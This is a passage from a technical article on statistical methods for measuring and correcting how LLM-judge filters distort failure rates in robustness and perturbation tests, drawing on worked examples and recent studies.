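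Instead of deleting rejected sentences, evaluators can generate replacements until one passes, and this choice can change the failure rate even if the judge is perfect. Suppose a test set has 500 short texts and 500 long ones, and each is perturbed once. The judge accepts 90% of the perturbed short texts, and the tested model fails on 10% of those accepted. The judge accepts 30% of the perturbed long texts, and the model fails on half of those accepted. Deleting the rejected texts leaves 450 short and 150 long, with 45 + 75 = 120 failures in 600, or 20%. Replacing them until every original has a valid version gives 50 + 250 = 300 failures in 1,000, or 30%. Both rates are correct, but short texts make up three quarters of the sample behind the first and half of the sample behind the second.

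The judge's mistakes matter more when evaluators try several perturbations of each original and count the original as a failure if any of them succeeds. In the worked example, 12.0% of candidates are valid sentences that the model fails on, but the lenient judge counts 18.6% as failures. With five independent candidates per original, a perfect judge would find at least one failure for 47% of the originals and the lenient judge for 64%, so the gap between them grows from 6.6 percentage points per candidate to 17 per original.

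Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, used this kind of count to test decision models, which choose an option or give a score instead of writing text. They attacked a model called Jev to produce 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 items, then gave the same versions to five other models. Two outside language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered each altered item without seeing the answer key. A successful attack passed the check only if both still gave the recorded answer. The check therefore tested whether the label still held, not whether the text was grammatical.

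| Tested model | Attack success rate, unchecked | Attack success rate, checked |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

Bosun looks the most robust before the check, but after it only Jev scores worse than Bosun. The check removes about three-quarters of AutoTrust's apparent failures but only about two-fifths of Bosun's. One possible explanation is that Bosun, with 1.7 billion parameters, fails on more harmless edits, while the larger AutoTrust fails mainly when an edit destroys information it needs.

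The rates after the check are probably too low. Lan and colleagues kept the denominator unchanged, so an item whose only successful perturbations failed the check still counts as withstood by the tested model. The check also rejects any valid text that either outside model gets wrong, and the tested models are likely to get some of the same texts wrong. On the task of predicting whether a market price will rise or fall, the check reduced Jev's rate from 85.9% to 19.7%, but two outside models that can't predict prices would reject most of the items even if the edits were harmless.

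### How many reported failures are genuine

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks a model without needing the correct answers. The tester specifies how a change to the input should affect the output, for example that a paraphrase should leave it the same, and counts any other result as a failure. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) implemented 36 such rules and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The average failure rate was 18%, with individual rules ranging from 0% to 80%.

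The researchers then read 967 of the apparent failures and considered 62% of them genuine. The remaining 38% is about the same as the share in the worked example, where invalid sentences account for 72 of the lenient judge's 186 failures, or 39%.

Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a program that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 for the more complex rewrites because they expect language models to produce grammatical text, but they did not formally validate its output. Hermes 2 was also one of the tested models, which they acknowledge may have introduced bias.

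Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because a similarity score treated "unknown" and an equivalent reply as different answers. In a task that asked for the relation between two people or things, 24% arose because more than one answer was right, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles I and Charles II. Even with a perfect judge, a filter for test sentences would have prevented none of these false alarms.

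Multiplying 18% by 62% gives about 11%, which is not a reliable estimate of how often the models really failed. The researchers read about three failures for each combination of model, task and rule, so a rule with a handful of failures counted as much toward the 62% as one with thousands. The calculation would also leave in the denominator any faulty tests that the models passed.

Repeating the tests doesn't reliably expose the faulty ones. Cho and colleagues reran every apparent failure nine more times. In the sample they had read, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad inputs failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. Rerunning a test doesn't fix a bad sentence, but a model that fails on a good sentence may get it right on another attempt.

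This problem is older than large language models. Cho and colleagues list false-alarm rates from 15 earlier studies that applied metamorphic testing to language software. The rates range from 0% to 57% and are highest in translation.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, suggests rerunning such tests whenever a model changes and checking whether the failure rate has changed. This is reasonable with a fixed set of sentences, because the invalid ones are the same each time. It doesn't work with a self-judgement filter, because updating the model also changes the test sentences. An update that only made the model a stricter judge could lower the failure rate from 27.0% to 16.7% without making the model more robust.

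*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how correcting for false successes can change the ranking of attacks. People labeled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The study then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, went from the highest success rate in the comparison to the lowest. Each attempt is another chance for the judge to flag a harmless response.

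People labelled only responses that the judge had flagged, so this correction can remove false successes but can't add real ones that the judge missed. Checking only the kept sentences in a robustness test has the same limitation. It would find the 20 invalid sentences that the strict judge kept, but not the 36 genuine failures that the judge discarded. Removing the 20 would move the measured rate further from the true rate, from 16.7% to 15.2% (84/554.4).

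### Whether stricter filtering changes the conclusions

Tightening a filter and repeating the analysis is another way to find out how much the filter matters. When Morris and colleagues did this with older attacks on BERT, success rates fell by more than 70 points, but those attacks had produced many bad sentences. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, started from paraphrases that were mostly good.

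GPT-4.1-mini reworded questions from four benchmarks, then answered yes or no to whether each rewording kept the original meaning. An entailment model also had to confirm that the original and the rewording each implied the other. GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the tested models, so in its case the filter was partly self-judgement, though it was asked about meaning, not grammar. Annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

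For GSM8K, the researchers repeated the analysis with two stricter filters, which also required a yes from either GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The table shows how often a model's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across the paraphrases, for seven of the models:

| Tested model | Original filter | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
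|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.69% | 2.08% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.12% | 2.69% | 2.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 11.56% | 12.77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |
| Paraphrases per question | 8.44 | 4.37 | 7.30 |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. Their main finding does hold. Models still give different answers when the wording changes, even when overall accuracy barely changes, and weak models still do so far more often than strong ones.

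The size of the effect is less certain for the strong models. GPT-4.1-mini's rate halved when GPT-5 was added to the filter, and GPT-4.1's fell by more than a third, while the weakest models' rates barely changed. Strong models make few genuine errors, so a few bad paraphrases could explain the difference. GPT-5 may also have rejected some valid paraphrases that are hard for strong models, which would lower their rates too. GPT-4.1-mini's change amounts to only about 13 of the 989 questions.

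The researchers also compared how many questions a model got right under at least one wording with how many it got right under every wording. They report that the gap remained substantial under all three filters. The stricter count is very sensitive to bad paraphrases, because a single one can keep a question from counting as right. For the original GSM8K paraphrases, 92.4% agreement would imply that 7.6% were bad, if people saw only paraphrases that had passed. If the bad ones were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one. At 97.7% agreement and 7.30 paraphrases per question, the share would be about 16%.

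The filter with GPT-5.4-mini removed 48% of the paraphrases that the original filter had kept. If only 7.6% of the paraphrases kept by the original filter were bad, GPT-5.4-mini must have wrongly rejected at least four in ten of the good ones. Yet the rates for most models changed little, so the good paraphrases it discarded can't have been mainly the ones that changed the models' answers. The most common answer is an insensitive measure, since losing a few paraphrases often leaves it unchanged. Even so, a judge can discard a large share of the good sentences with little effect on the score, provided that the tested model would have done about as well on them as on the rest.

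## Measuring and correcting the filter's errors

The worked example with 1,000 candidates started from a known true failure rate of 20%. In a real test, evaluators know only the judge's verdicts and the tested model's answers, so they need people to label some of the sentences to measure how far the filter has distorted the score.

### An audit of kept and rejected sentences

Candidates fall into four groups, depending on whether the judge kept or rejected them and whether the tested model failed on them. Evaluators draw a random sample from each group and shuffle the samples together. Several people then label each sampled sentence as valid or invalid without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's answer. If the test also needs the recorded answer to be right, they should see the original sentence and label the recorded answer's correctness separately.

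The table shows a possible result for the lenient judge, with 50 sentences from each group:

| Group | Candidates | Valid in the sample of 50 | Estimated valid in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, failed | 186 | 31 | 115.3 |
| Kept, handled | 504 | 45 | 453.6 |
| Rejected, failed | 174 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Rejected, handled | 136 | 9 | 24.5 |

The last column is each group's size multiplied by the share of its sample that people considered valid. The estimated failure rate is (115.3 + 7.0) / 600.4, or 20.4%, plus or minus about 3.4 points at 95% confidence. The weighting is essential because pooling the 87 valid sentences in the samples, 33 of them failures, would give 38%.

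Labelling only the kept sentences can't reveal how many valid sentences the judge rejected. The judge would have wrongly rejected 5% of all valid sentences if 30 of the 310 rejected sentences were valid, and 26% if 200 were. An audit of the 690 kept sentences would give the same result in both cases.

Evaluators must also decide how to divide the labels among the groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways of doing this on datasets that already had human labels. They recommend starting by grouping items by the automatic judge's score, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and weighting each group's average human label by that size. Taking proportionally more labels from some groups helped on some datasets. On others it increased the error, because the judge gave confident scores to items on which the human labels varied a lot.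 This suggests that it is risky to take very few labels from the sentences a filter's judge rejected most confidently.

Choosing the group sizes from a small pilot sample was also risky. On a question-answering dataset, it made the estimates more accurate for most systems, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

The equal samples in the table include a larger share of the failed candidates than proportional sampling would. This helps because errors in counting failures have the largest effect when the failure rate is low. Dividing the same 200 labels in proportion to group size would give a margin of nearly four points.

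### How many labels an audit needs

To estimate a share p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, evaluators need about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

labelled sentences. If they expect about 5% of the kept sentences to be invalid and want to know the share to within two points, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456. If three people label each sentence, that makes 1,368 individual labels, which would cost about $82 at the six cents per rating that Morris and colleagues paid.

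Calculating how many labels are needed requires a guess at the error share. With the lenient judge, 17.4% of the kept sentences are invalid, and the same margin would require about 1,380 labels. Halving the margin requires four times as many. A small test needs fewer labels because the sample is a large part of the whole. For 690 kept sentences and an error share of 5%, about 275 labels are enough. The rejected sentences need a separate sample.

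### Correcting the count with the judge's error rates

Evaluators who know how often the judge errs can work backwards from its verdicts to the number of valid sentences. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Sensitivity is the share of valid sentences that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid sentences that it rejects. The correction is

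true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The lenient judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. It accepted 186 of the 360 failed candidates. If all 360 had been invalid, it would have accepted 30% of them, or 108. Each valid sentence raises the expected number of acceptances by 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so the extra 78 acceptances imply 78 / 0.65 = 120 valid sentences. The judge also accepted 504 of the 640 handled candidates. It would have accepted 192 if all 640 had been invalid, so the same calculation gives (504 − 192) / 0.65 = 480 valid sentences. The corrected failure rate is therefore 120 of 600 valid sentences, or 20%.

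This calculation also requires the tested model's answers on the rejected sentences. Discarding them before the test saves some computing time but makes the correction impossible.

The correction also needs the right error rates for both the sentences the tested model fails on and those it handles. The strict judge from the earlier example has a specificity of 0.95 and an overall sensitivity of 0.924. Using that overall sensitivity for both groups gives a corrected failure rate of 14.9%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 16.7%. Using separate sensitivities of 0.70 for failed sentences and 0.98 for handled ones gives exactly 20%. So a correction can make the score worse when the judge tends to reject the sentences the tested model fails on, which is the bias evaluators would most want to remove.

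Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can also reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

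These intervals were so wide because the judge was poor at marking Gemma's answers. The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09, and dividing by a small number magnifies sampling errors. With a divisor of 0.65, an error of one percentage point in the accepted share becomes about 1.5 points. With the error rates that Hasan and colleagues measured for the smallest Qwen 3 model on logic questions, the divisor would be 0.027 and the error would become 37 points. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and stating whether they are the same for the models being compared.

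Fiedler's judges graded answers, whereas a filter judges test sentences. If all the models are tested on the same candidate sentences, a fixed judge has the same overall error rates for all of them. But each model fails on different sentences, so the judge's error rates on failed sentences still have to be measured on each model's own failures.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to model judges and add a confidence interval. Their method uses a large set with only the judge's verdicts and a smaller calibration set that people have also labelled. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected share is

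√[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − v)²·sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + v²·se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)

Here A is the share of the n candidates that were accepted, v is the corrected estimate of the share that are valid, and se and sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ valid and m₀ invalid sentences. The first term accounts for random variation in which candidates the program produced, and the other two account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

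Suppose the calibration set has 100 valid and 100 invalid sentences. For the 360 failed candidates, the formula then gives 120 valid failures, plus or minus 45. Without the first term, the margin would still be about 34. The four-group audit estimated the same number to within about 23 using half as many labels, so direct labelling is better when people can label sentences from the test itself.

The formula also covers only one share at a time. A failure rate combines two corrected counts, so evaluators would need something like a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the sentences. Fiedler uses this method to compare models.

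Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a random tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Evaluators with a fixed number of human labels can sometimes do better by averaging the labels and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than that average. A judge that is equally accurate on valid and invalid sentences meets their condition for improving on the average, even with unlimited verdicts, only if it is right at least 85% of the time when half of the sentences are valid, or about 93% when nine in ten are. Some judges meet the condition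 on easier tasks, as GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, and checking a sentence's grammar may well be one of those easier tasks.

The method treats human labels as the truth and assumes that the judge behaves the same way in both sets. When the judge's accuracy depends on a property such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long items separately. Its accuracy also differs between the failed and handled groups, so the same approach applies to them.

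### Prediction-powered inference

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes corrections that model the judge's error rates, like Rogan and Gladen's, from those that don't. Prediction-powered inference is the best-known method that doesn't model them. People label a random sample of the candidates, and the evaluators subtract the human total for that sample from the judge's total for it. They then subtract this difference from the judge's total for the full set.

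In the worked example, the judge accepted 69.0% of all candidates, and 18.6% of all candidates were accepted failures. Suppose people label 200 random candidates and consider 121 valid, including 25 failures. The judge had accepted 139 of the same 200, including 38 failures, so its figures for the sample are 9.0 and 6.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting these differences from the percentages for all candidates gives 60.0% valid candidates and 12.1% valid failures, for a failure rate of 12.1/60.0, or 20.2%.

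The method doesn't require an estimate of the judge's sensitivity for failed and handled sentences, because a random sample contains both kinds of error in the right proportions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the method gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. If the verdicts are useless, the estimate is just the average of the human labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

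The labelled sample must come from the same set of sentences as the score. Suppose the labels come from an older batch in which 90% of the sentences were valid. The lenient judge would have accepted 88.5% of that batch, so the correction would add 1.5 points to its 69.0% and estimate that 70.5% of the new candidates are valid, when only 60% are. Rogan–Gladen would still give 60% if the judge's error rates were the same on both batches. This is why Lee and colleagues prefer it when the labelled and unlabelled sets differ.

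Evaluators can also apply the method group by group. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, expect this to help when the judge is more accurate on some groups than on others. With a plain yes-or-no judge, however, the four-group audit already achieves everything the correction could. All the verdicts within a group are the same, so the share of yes verdicts in the sample always equals the share in the whole group, leaving nothing to correct. If the judge gives a probability, evaluators can divide the sentences into finer groups by score. When Liu and colleagues did this with ten score bands, the best fixed correction in their main comparisons reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, so an evaluator can reasonably skip the correction.

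### Testing whether a model can replace a human judge

To check in advance whether a model is good enough to use, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing it with individual people in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluators set one person aside and check, for each item, whether the model's label or that person's label better matches the others' labels. A tie counts in favor of both.

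They then test whether the model's share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. They suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the test for each person, adjust for the number of comparisons, and accept the model if it passes the test against at least half of the people.

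The basic test has a serious weakness for filters, because it can pass a useless judge when most candidates are valid. Suppose three crowd workers agree perfectly that 95 of 100 sentences are valid. A judge that labels every sentence valid ties with each worker on 95 sentences and loses on five. Its deficit of 0.05 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.012), so it passes. Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a version that gives each label equal total weight. The five invalid sentences together then count as much as the 95 valid ones, and the judge fails. Results also become unreliable if the crowd workers judge poorly or disagree often, so the researchers advise always reporting how well they agreed.

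*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which large crowdsourced projects rarely meet. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures how much chance-corrected agreement changes. The model passes if the evaluators can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. In the example above, people don't disagree at all, so no added disagreement is allowed and the judge that always says yes fails.

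Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed the test in 35.3% of the combinations with the default prompt and 47.3% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise using it only if chance-corrected agreement among people is at least 0.2, because even random labels can pass when agreement is below 0.1. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, agreement about synonym substitutions was close to 0.2 or below it, so the test might not be usable for those substitutions.

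A pass means that the judge resembles a typical human judge, and people have biases too. Neither a pass nor a high agreement rate rules out that the valid sentences the judge rejects are mostly ones the tested model gets wrong.

### Cheaper safeguards

Evaluators who can't afford a full audit can still limit some of the damage:

| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed judge for all tested models | Score differences that come from unequal filters | The judge's own mistakes, which may favour models like it |
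| A judge from another developer | Self-preference | Mistakes that most models share |
| Several judges who must all agree | False acceptances | False rejections, which increase |
| Repeated prompts and a majority vote | Verdicts that depend on chance or wording | Gaps in what the judge knows |
| People review the rejected sentences | False rejections | False acceptances |
| Scores with and without the filter | Neither, but readers can see how much the filter matters | Both |

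Some of these work better or worse depending on which mistakes the judge makes. The next table applies three of them to the lenient and strict judges, again with a true failure rate of 20%. It assumes that when two judges must agree, they have the same error rates and err independently within each group.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Filter alone | 27.0% | 16.7% |
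| Two such judges must agree | 22.5% | 11.4% |
| People review the rejected sentences | 26.7% | 21.3% |

Requiring two judges to agree brings the lenient judge's score closer to the truth but moves the strict judge's score further away, because a second strict judge discards even more of the genuine failures. Real judges share many errors, so both changes would probably be smaller. Human review, which Tang and Qu recommend for items that a model flags, barely changes the lenient judge's score but corrects most of the strict judge's error. It requires reading about 426 sentences. An evaluator who doesn't know whether their judge is lenient or strict can't tell which remedy to choose, but even a small audit of both kept and rejected sentences would help them find out.

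Publishing the scores with and without the filter takes almost no extra work if the tested model has already answered every candidate. However, the true rate may not lie between the two scores, since both are too high with the lenient judge.

Repeated prompting seems to help only a little. In tests by Omar and colleagues, a majority vote over different prompts passed in 41.3% of cases, compared with 37.3% for a plain prompt without examples. Calderon and colleagues found that combining several models and prompts was no better than giving one model four worked examples.

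Detecting a judge whose verdicts hardly depend on the sentences takes even less work. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, add increasing amounts of noise to a model's input, repeat each level five times and test whether accuracy falls. On four sets of texts, where the noise consisted of typos and missing or inserted words, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell significantly every time. On tables of numbers, it fell significantly for only about a third of the classification tasks. An evaluator could adapt this test by damaging good sentences increasingly heavily and checking that the judge accepts fewer of them. A judge that keeps accepting them is clearly unfit, but one that passes may still use a different threshold from people for what counts as a good sentence.
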